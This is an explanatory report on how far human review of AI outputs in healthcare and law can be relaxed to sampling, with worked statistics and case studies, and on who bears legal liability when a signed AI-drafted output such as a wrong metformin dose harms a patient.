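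The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found potential weaknesses that deliberate misuse could exploit. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, later slides for the medical board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, that an independent evaluation had begun, and that one drug had come off the list.

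Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first stage, so these results don't show how the system performs when no physician can stop a renewal. The number of reviews is also small, because the agreement's count of 250 patients covers all 192 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug. Some press reports have described 250 reviews for each class of drug, which would be a much better test. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that renewals often require individual judgment about whether a patient's condition has changed or a laboratory test is overdue. That is more true of the blood thinners and heart-rhythm drugs on the list than of the vitamins.

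### What a clean run can prove

Suppose that each output has the same probability *p* of containing an error, and that errors are independent. The chance of finding none in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean run leaves plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 clean cases, 1.2% after 250, and 0.6% after 500. One error in 100 cases raises the upper bound to about 4.7%.

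Physicians may disagree with some of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96%, a physician would disagree with about four of the 100, and the chance of no disagreements would be less than 2%. The state therefore needs a rule, preferably adopted before it sees the results, for which disagreements count as errors and how many are too many.

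The same formula gives the chance that a random sample will contain at least one error, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Outputs checked | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong | Chance if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

A reviewer who checks 50 prescriptions will therefore usually find nothing wrong even if one in every hundred is wrong.

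These figures assume that the reviewer misses nothing. If the reviewer catches only a fraction *d* of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after a clean run becomes 3/(*nd*). The physicians who reviewed AI replies in the simulated inbox caught about a third of the errors. At that rate, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 9% after 100 clean cases, or 1.8% after 500. Some errors also can't be detected at the time of review, such as those caused by an allergy that the patient doesn't yet know about.

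The figures also assume that the system and its patients stay the same. A new model, a new instruction or a new drug can suddenly change the error rate. The first people to try an app may be younger and healthier than those who join later. Errors may not be independent either, because one faulty rule can affect every patient with the same combination of drugs.

Sampling after release also delays the discovery of errors. If physicians check a random 5% of renewals, the system will release an average of 20 faulty ones before a physician sees one, whatever the error rate. If they check 10%, the average is ten. If physicians recognise only a third of the faulty renewals they see, the system will release an average of 60 or 30, respectively, before they recognise one. This may be tolerable for vitamin D but probably isn't for a blood thinner.

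### Laboratory results released by rule

Hospital laboratories stopped having a person review every result long before generative AI. Their analysers process huge numbers of blood samples, and most of the results are unremarkable. Under a practice called autoverification, software releases a result without human review if it passes fixed checks such as these:

- the analyser reported no fault, and its control samples gave the expected values;
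- the result falls within limits that the laboratory has set;
- the result is not so dangerous that someone must phone the doctor;
- the result is close enough to the patient's previous one.

A technologist examines the rest. If a patient's potassium was 4.1 last week and is 6.5 today, the patient may be in danger. But red blood cells may have burst in the tube and leaked potassium, or the tube may be mislabeled. The technologist can inspect the sample and ask for another.

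The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, requires that a laboratory's director approve the use of autoverification and that staff test the rules before relying on them. The laboratory must also be able to suspend the automatic release of results when an instrument or the program has a problem.

Fixed rules are easier to validate than a language model. Staff can enter a potassium of 6.5 and confirm that the software holds it, and it will then hold every such result until someone changes the rule. An AI scribe that has handled 500 notes correctly may still get the dose wrong in a similar one. But a clinic can add fixed rules to generative software, such as a rule that holds every note that continues metformin when the patient's latest kidney result is below a certain level. This rule would have stopped the note with the wrong dose, as long as the kidney result was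 in the chart.

### How courts accepted sampling in document review

In a large lawsuit, lawyers may have to search millions of emails for those relevant to the dispute. With technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents, and software learns from the labels and ranks the rest. Lawyers might never open the lowest-ranked documents. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved this method for a case with about three million emails. The plan included checking a random sample of 2,399 documents the software had set aside, to see whether it had missed anything important.

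Courts and lawyers judge a document search mainly by its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it finds. Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant. A third measure, elusion, is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, and lawyers estimate it from a random sample.

Suppose software selects 100,000 documents out of a million, and 80,000 of them are relevant. Lawyers then check 2,000 of the 900,000 discarded documents and find 20 relevant ones, so elusion is 1%. The discarded pile probably contains about 9,000 relevant documents, which makes recall 80,000 out of 89,000, or about 90%. If only 9,000 of the selected documents had been relevant, the same 1% elusion would mean a recall of 50%. A low error rate in the discarded pile therefore doesn't prove that the search found most of the relevant documents.

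A 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* set out a more careful test. A lawyer familiar with the case would re-examine up to 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from. These included 2,000 that the software had excluded and others that human reviewers had marked relevant or irrelevant. The order treated a recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as sufficient proof of one.

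Reading everything doesn't guarantee better figures than these, even though they look low. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011) found that technology-assisted review achieved an average recall of 77% and a precision of 85%, against 59% and 32% for manual review. The law also requires only a reasonable search, in proportion to what is at stake. The lawyer who signs the response to the other side vouches for a reasonable inquiry, not for having read every discarded email. Missing a quarter of the relevant emails may be acceptable on those terms. Clinics should copy the blind sampling but set a stricter threshold, because they can't accept missing a quarter of the dangerous drug interactions.

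### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina without early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines retinal photographs taken in a primary care clinic and gives a result without a clinician interpreting them. It refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

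Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 patients at ten clinics. It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The researchers compared its results with an independent reading centre's assessment of more detailed images. This comparison is better evidence than the rate of agreement between the company's own doctors and its software.

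At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would refer 87 of them and 84 healthy people. Specialists would examine 171 people instead of 1,000. The software would miss the other 13 people with the disease, and no doctor would review their images. The disease usually progresses slowly, so the next yearly test gives another chance to detect it, although some of them will not come back.

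For many patients, the realistic alternative to AI screening is no examination. In a randomized trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024), every young person with diabetes in the group offered AI screening completed an eye examination, compared with 22% in the group referred to an eye doctor. A specialist would have caught the other 13 cases, but only in patients who made an appointment.

### Garfield AI

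In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI, the first law firm there to provide services through AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 by drafting letters and court documents for small claims. The regulator required checks on quality, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The software needs the client's approval for each step and may not propose case law, because of the risk of hallucination. Named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces.

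Philip Young, a solicitor and the firm's co-founder, planned to check every output at first and move to a sample later. Sampling is more reasonable here than at a general law firm because the firm's scope is narrow, and most claims follow the same steps and involve modest sums. Barring case law also prevents the invented citations that have embarrassed many lawyers.

Client approval is less useful as a check. A builder can confirm that a customer owes £4,000, but may not notice that the claim names the wrong company or miscalculates the interest. Fixed rules could be used to check the defendant's name against the companies register and recalculate the interest on every claim, leaving solicitors to sample the parts that need judgment. The regulator did not announce an error rate at which sampling would become acceptable.

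### The Swedish mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. A randomized trial of about 106,000 women compared this practice with AI-supported reading (Gommers et al., 2026, The Lancet). In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

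Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. This is close to the 45% reduction expected if one scan in ten had two readings and the rest had one, because 100 scans would need 110 readings instead of 200.

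This is strong evidence for redistributing human attention, because a radiologist still read every scan. The trial did not test letting software clear the low-risk scans by itself. It also can't separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. Concentrating the second reading on high-risk scans may also help with the rarity problem, since the second readers see cancer more often. But a radiologist who knows a scan has a low score may look at it less carefully.

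A clinic could have the doctor who saw the patient check every AI-drafted note, and have a pharmacist also check those that involve a high-risk drug or a changed dose. This would take less of the pharmacist's time than checking every note, and would probably prevent more harm than checking a random sample of the same size. The clinic would still need to check a small random sample of the other notes to measure how often they contain errors.

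### When to return to full review

Before an organisation starts sampling, it should decide what would make it stop. Once staff are used to the time saved, they will be tempted to explain away each new error.

| Event | Why the earlier evidence may no longer hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, its instructions or its data sources | The clean cases came from a different system | Repeat the first stage |
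| The organisation adds a drug, a type of claim or a new group of patients | Reviewers have seen few or no such cases | Review every output in the new category |
| An error causes serious harm, or nearly does | The errors may be worse than anyone assumed | Stop automatic release of similar outputs and look for the cause |
| Errors in the random sample exceed a preset limit | The error rate has probably risen | Review every output until a new run meets the standard |
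| Referrals, rejections or complaints change sharply | The software or the people using it may have changed | Enlarge the sample while someone investigates |
| Reviewers miss too many planted errors | Recent clean samples prove little | Restore full review with different reviewers or better evidence |

The preset limit should allow for chance. Suppose a clinic accepts a 1% error rate, checks 100 random outputs a month, and returns to full review if it finds four or more errors. If the rate stays at 1%, the clinic has about a 2% chance of a false alarm in any month. If the rate rises to 5%, the clinic has a 74% chance of noticing in the first month. For errors that could kill someone, a single confirmed case should be enough to return to full review.

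Doctronic's agreement with the state requires monthly reports on agreement rates, complaints and any harm the company learns of, and either side can end the pilot at any time. But it sets no numerical limit that would automatically return the pilot to full review, so officials would have to argue over whether each bad month justified intervening.

Restoring full review protects only future patients. The organisation must also look for the same fault in outputs it has already released, much as cytology laboratories re-examine old slides after finding a serious abnormality. The model version in the audit trail shows which outputs to check.

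Returning to full review also takes more staff time. A clinic whose software handles 1,000 renewals a week and whose physicians check 50 would suddenly need 20 times as much review. If it has already reassigned the other physicians to new patients, it won't have enough reviewers, and those it has will approve each renewal with a quick click. The clinic should keep enough trained reviewers on call, or stop accepting requests until it can review them properly.

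## Who is liable when a signed output is wrong

An error that gets past the reviewer and the monthly sample can injure a patient, who may then claim compensation. Suppose the signed note with the wrong metformin dose comes from an English hospital. A colleague renews the prescription from the note, so the patient keeps taking 850 mg instead of 500 mg. Because her kidneys are weak, the drug builds up in her blood, and she spends two weeks in hospital with lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid. She could claim against the doctor, the hospital or the company that makes the scribe, and would have to prove something different against each.

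Few claims about harm from AI have reached the English courts. The fullest guide is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement whose final version appeared in July 2026. The statement isn't binding, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive. The taskforce concludes that the existing law of contract and negligence can deal with most AI harms. AI has no legal personality, so a patient can't sue an AI scribe.

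### The claim against the doctor

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it, and injured her as a result. Nobody would dispute the duty. English courts judge breach by the test from the 1957 case *Bolam*, under which doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, that practice must also stand up to logical scrutiny.

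The doctor might argue that busy colleagues all skim their notes. That could work under *Bolam* if responsible doctors would defend the habit, but a judge could reject it under *Bolitho*, because checking one dose takes seconds and a wrong one can put a patient in hospital. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), professionals who don't understand their AI tool, or don't oversee its output properly, risk being found negligent.

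Doctors are in a stronger position when the AI gives advice. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) imagines a diagnostic tool that fails to flag a brain tumour, so the doctor orders no further tests. Relying on the tool is normally reasonable if it has been recommended by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. It is not reasonable if the patient's other results contradict the tool, or if the tool was not built for that kind of patient. If the doctor's reliance was reasonable, there is no breach and the claim against the doctor fails, even though the patient was harmed. This defence hardly fits the metformin note, because the doctor knew the right dose and the software was only supposed to write it down.

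The patient must also show that she would probably have avoided the injury if the doctor had taken reasonable care. If experts put the chance that the lower dose would have prevented it at 60%, she recovers full damages, but at 40% she ordinarily recovers nothing.

The colleague who renewed the prescription without checking her kidney results may also have been negligent. When several breaches contribute to one injury and nobody can show that any one of them was necessary for it, English courts sometimes accept proof that a breach "materially contributed" to the damage. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts should not do the same in cases involving AI. Defendants can also ask the court to reduce the damages if the injured person was partly to blame. The taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing it is hazardous. A patient who takes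 the dose printed on the pharmacy's label is much less at fault, even if she half remembers hearing a different number.

### What the signature and the log prove

The signature shows that the doctor approved the note, but not that the doctor was careless, since a careful reader can also miss an error. The log is better evidence of whether the doctor took care. It will help the patient's case if it shows that the draft contained 850 mg and that the doctor signed its 400 words after ten seconds, and the doctor's case if it shows that the doctor replayed the part of the recording about drugs.

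Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who consult a chatbot write down why they used it, what they asked and why they agreed with the answer. This is sensible for an occasional difficult diagnosis. A doctor who signs 30 scribe notes a day won't do it, so the hospital needs software that keeps the record automatically.

A missing log can count against whoever should have kept it. Berz discusses two English cases. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court judged the worker's evidence more generously and the employer's more sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the defendant did not produce a call log but had no duty to preserve one, and the court refused to draw a similar inference. Hospitals must keep proper medical records, but it isn't clear that this duty covers a scribe's unedited draft. A hospital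 that deletes its drafts may therefore avoid the inference, but it also loses evidence that could have cleared its doctor.

### The claim against the hospital

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so if the doctor was careless, the patient can recover from the hospital. This doesn't extend to an AI scribe, because the doctrine covers only the acts of legal persons. In the United States, many doctors who work in hospitals are independent contractors, which often gives the hospital a defence.

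The patient can also argue that the hospital was careless, for example because it bought the scribe without testing it, gave no training, or scheduled so many appointments that nobody could check a note. Log entries showing that most of the clinic's doctors signed within ten seconds would support this argument, because they suggest that the fault was not just one person's lapse.

An NHS hospital trust also has a non-delegable duty to treat its patients safely. It can give the work to somebody else but remains responsible for how it is done. The taskforce concludes that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm that AI causes within the scope of the duty, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) likewise notes that a trust can't escape liability by blaming its supplier.

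For this patient, the hospital is the obvious defendant. NHS trusts pay into a shared scheme that covers clinical negligence, so the doctor is unlikely to pay any of the damages. American doctors more often face claims in their own names. Their insurers usually pay, but any payment on a doctor's behalf is recorded in a national database that hospitals consult before appointing or reappointing a doctor.

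### The claim against the software's maker

In a product liability claim, the patient must prove that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect injured her, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. In Britain, she may struggle to show that AI software is a "product", because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written with physical goods in mind. Clyde & Co thinks the Act may cover a scanner with built-in AI but not a chatbot. An AI scribe that the hospital uses as an online service probably falls outside it. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened in October 2026 and closes on January 14, 2027, could lead to a change.

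In 2024, the European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. According to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*, member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, so an AI scribe sold in 2025 stays under the old rules unless its maker substantially modifies it. If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

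Several of the directive's rules would help this patient if she lived in an EU country. Once she presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the maker proves otherwise. The maker can't limit its liability to her by contract, and that liability doesn't shrink because a third party contributed to the injury. The doctor's careless signature therefore wouldn't protect the maker, although the maker could still try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

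The signature may still help the maker at an earlier stage. The maker will argue that its instructions told doctors to review every draft, so nobody was entitled to expect a perfect one. The patient's best answer is the evidence on how often doctors catch errors in AI drafts. If most doctors in experiments miss them, a maker that relies on doctors' review to make its product safe knows, or should know, that the review won't make it safe.

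A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault and causation easier to prove in ordinary negligence claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Berz criticises the proposal for assuming that a clinician who acts on AI advice raises no special problems, but patients are worse off without it. Claims against European doctors and hospitals still depend on each country's rules of evidence. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

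### Contracts and insurance

A hospital that compensates a patient may try to recover the money from the AI tool's maker. Their contract may include an indemnity, a promise by the maker to cover such losses. If it doesn't, an English court can order anyone else liable for the same injury to contribute a fair share. DAC Beachcroft points out that a contract can also set an accuracy threshold, which would be easier to enforce than a general promise of quality.

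Many software contracts limit what the vendor must pay. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of £20,000 and the patient receives £300,000, the hospital bears at least £280,000 however bad the software was, unless a court finds the cap unreasonable. In *AI in clinical documentation* (Castro, 2026), a physician describes the result for clinicians, who sign the output while the vendor disclaims responsibility. Doctors rarely see these contracts, let alone negotiate them.

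Insurance may not cover the loss when a signed output is wrong. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI", where a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes losses from AI-assisted decisions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies are separate from doctors' malpractice cover, so the Verisk wording matters more to the companies that sell and deploy AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of cover, including cover for professional errors. A policyholder is still liable for an excluded loss but has no insurance to pay for it, so a doctor in private practice should ask the malpractice insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers notes drafted by AI.

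| Defendant | What the patient must prove | How the signature matters | How the log matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | The doctor approved the note carelessly and this caused the injury | It shows who approved the wrong dose | It can show whether the doctor checked the dose |
| The hospital, as employer | The same, and that the doctor was an employee at work | It connects the employee to the note | It supplies the same evidence |
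| The hospital, for its own fault | It chose the tool, trained staff or set workloads carelessly | It matters little | It can show how fast all the doctors signed |
| The maker, under product liability | A defective product caused the injury | The maker can argue that a person should have caught the error | It can show that the error began in the software |

### When a lawyer signs

A client whose lawyer files a brief with invented cases can also sue for negligence. The breach is usually easy to prove, but the loss is harder because the client must show what a proper brief would have achieved. That means arguing the original case again within the negligence case. In *Mata*, the judge dismissed the claim because it was filed too late, so Mata would have struggled to show that real citations would have won it.

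In England, a client who lost a 40% chance of winning £100,000 can recover about £40,000. Most American courts require proof that the client would probably have won, so the same client would get nothing. The verification record helps show whether the lawyer opened the cited cases, but it provides little evidence of whether the client had a good claim. American lawyers have less freedom than software companies to limit their liability in advance, because professional rules forbid it unless the client has independent advice.

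Professionals may also be liable for not using AI. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports that the taskforce would ask whether a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism should have used it. The taskforce applies the same test to a radiologist who declines to use a system that is good at finding tumours. Berz would impose such a duty on a doctor only if regulators have approved the tool, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can make sense of its output. This is safer than relying on a better average score alone, because an average can hide poor results for a minority of patients.

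### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether following AI advice protects a physician from liability. The researchers recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a physician treating ovarian cancer with a chemotherapy drug. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

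*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. German courts usually appoint a medical expert to advise on negligence, so the study included 248 German physicians as well as members of the public.

| AI's advice and physician's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
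|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the physician who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose, and so both overruled the AI and departed from normal care. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, a physician who rejected it and gave the standard one gained no clear protection. The German physicians gave about the same rating to accepting the AI's advice whichever dose it recommended, which suggests that they gave that advice more weight than the public did. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. The two samples came from different recruitment services, so the drop may not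 reflect a change in public opinion.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave more than 1,300 people cases where a radiologist had overlooked a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned. The share was half when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often it wrongly cleared scans reduced the share from half to one-third.

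An audit trail that records every AI finding also records evidence against each radiologist who overrules a correct one. The hospital should keep the AI's error rates with those findings so a jury can see how often the AI raises false alarms.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 participants in which the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The extra reading lowered the radiologist's perceived liability even though the patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions.

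These experiments don't predict verdicts. Participants read a short story without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues told their participants that the decision had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing for a patient to prove. Most real claims settle before trial. The physicians in these stories made deliberate choices, but the doctor in the metformin case didn't notice the dose, and a jury might be much less forgiving of that oversight.

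Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, argues that radiologists have strong reasons not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will be used against them. They may order extra tests instead, which cost money and worry patients. Reviewers who are afraid to overrule the software are also less likely to correct its errors.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and pilots with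 little practice in flying by hand at high altitude had to take over.

Lawton and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They argue that the usual arrangement reduces the clinician to a "sanity check" on the AI but leaves them legally accountable for the decision. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe how a hospital could create this arrangement unintentionally. The hospital installs an accurate system for detecting sepsis, asks physicians only to validate its suggestions, and gives them more patients because validation is quick. The physicians soon have no time to do anything but agree, so when the system is wrong, the hospital still has a physician's approval on file.

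In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies may then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan. Green wrote about governments, but a hospital could apply the same test before it buys an AI scribe.

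Negligence law gives the signer some protection, because liability depends on what was reasonable in the circumstances. English courts make some allowance for a doctor in an emergency but much less for inexperience, and a routine shortage of time is a weak excuse for signing a wrong dose.

Defenders of named sign-off argue that the threat of liability makes people check. But a doctor given 60 notes to read in an hour doesn't have time to check them, even under that threat. Defenders also argue that a named person can refuse to sign. A hospital can test this by counting how often its doctors reject drafts and asking what happened to those who did. If nobody has ever rejected one, doctors may not be able to refuse in practice.

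The third reply is that an injured patient needs someone to hold to account. Without a named signer, the hospital and the vendor might blame each other. But the person who can best explain what happened need not be the one who pays. The doctor can account for the approval, and face discipline if it was reckless, while the hospital compensates the patient. This keeps most of the benefit of a named signer and removes much of the unfairness.

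### Who else could pay

One alternative is to make developers liable when their software acts alone. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* summarises a proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues under which the developer is at fault if the software acted alone and the clinician used it properly, but the clinician is at fault if the software only assisted. Abràmoff founded the company behind the eye-screening system IDx-DR, and the company said it would accept liability for the system's diagnoses. Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that, under English law, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

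This works well when no clinician sees the output. But a developer could avoid liability by calling its product assistive and adding a box for a doctor to tick. It would be fairer to base liability on whether the doctor had the time and evidence to catch the error. The developer of an AI scribe that shows the recording beside each dose would then have a better defence than one whose product deletes the recording.

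Another option is to make the institution pay for harm from AI-assisted care whether or not anyone was careless. The hospital chooses the software and sets the workload, so it can prevent more errors than any single doctor. Suppose an extra minute of checking costs the hospital $3 a note and prevents two injuries in every 10,000 notes, each costing $50,000. Over 10,000 notes, the hospital would spend $30,000 to avoid $100,000 in damages. It will want its doctors to take the extra minute if it has to pay those damages, but if the doctors' insurers pay, it saves $30,000 by hurrying them. A doctor who owns a small clinic gains less, because the doctor is both the signer and the institution.

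The NHS trust's non-delegable duty already comes close to institutional liability. Vicarious liability currently covers only wrongs committed by a person, but Berz also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Phillip Morgan for a statute that would extend it to AI. The taskforce sees no need for new legislation, but Parliament may disagree. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists uncertain legal liability among the problems with existing protections, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists liability and redress among the gaps in British AI policy.

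Under no-fault compensation, patients would not have to prove that anyone was careless. New Zealand's public scheme pays for injuries caused by medical treatment, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. The United States has a similar scheme for certain vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose. Berz suggests that targeted schemes could make sense where AI makes it too hard to determine who was at fault.

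Under a no-fault scheme, the woman with lactic acidosis would still have to show that the wrong dose made her ill, and such schemes often pay less than a court would. If every hospital and developer paid the same levy, they would have less reason to prevent errors. A scheme could charge each of them according to the injuries its software caused, but it would need reliable records of which draft was wrong, which software version produced it and who approved it.
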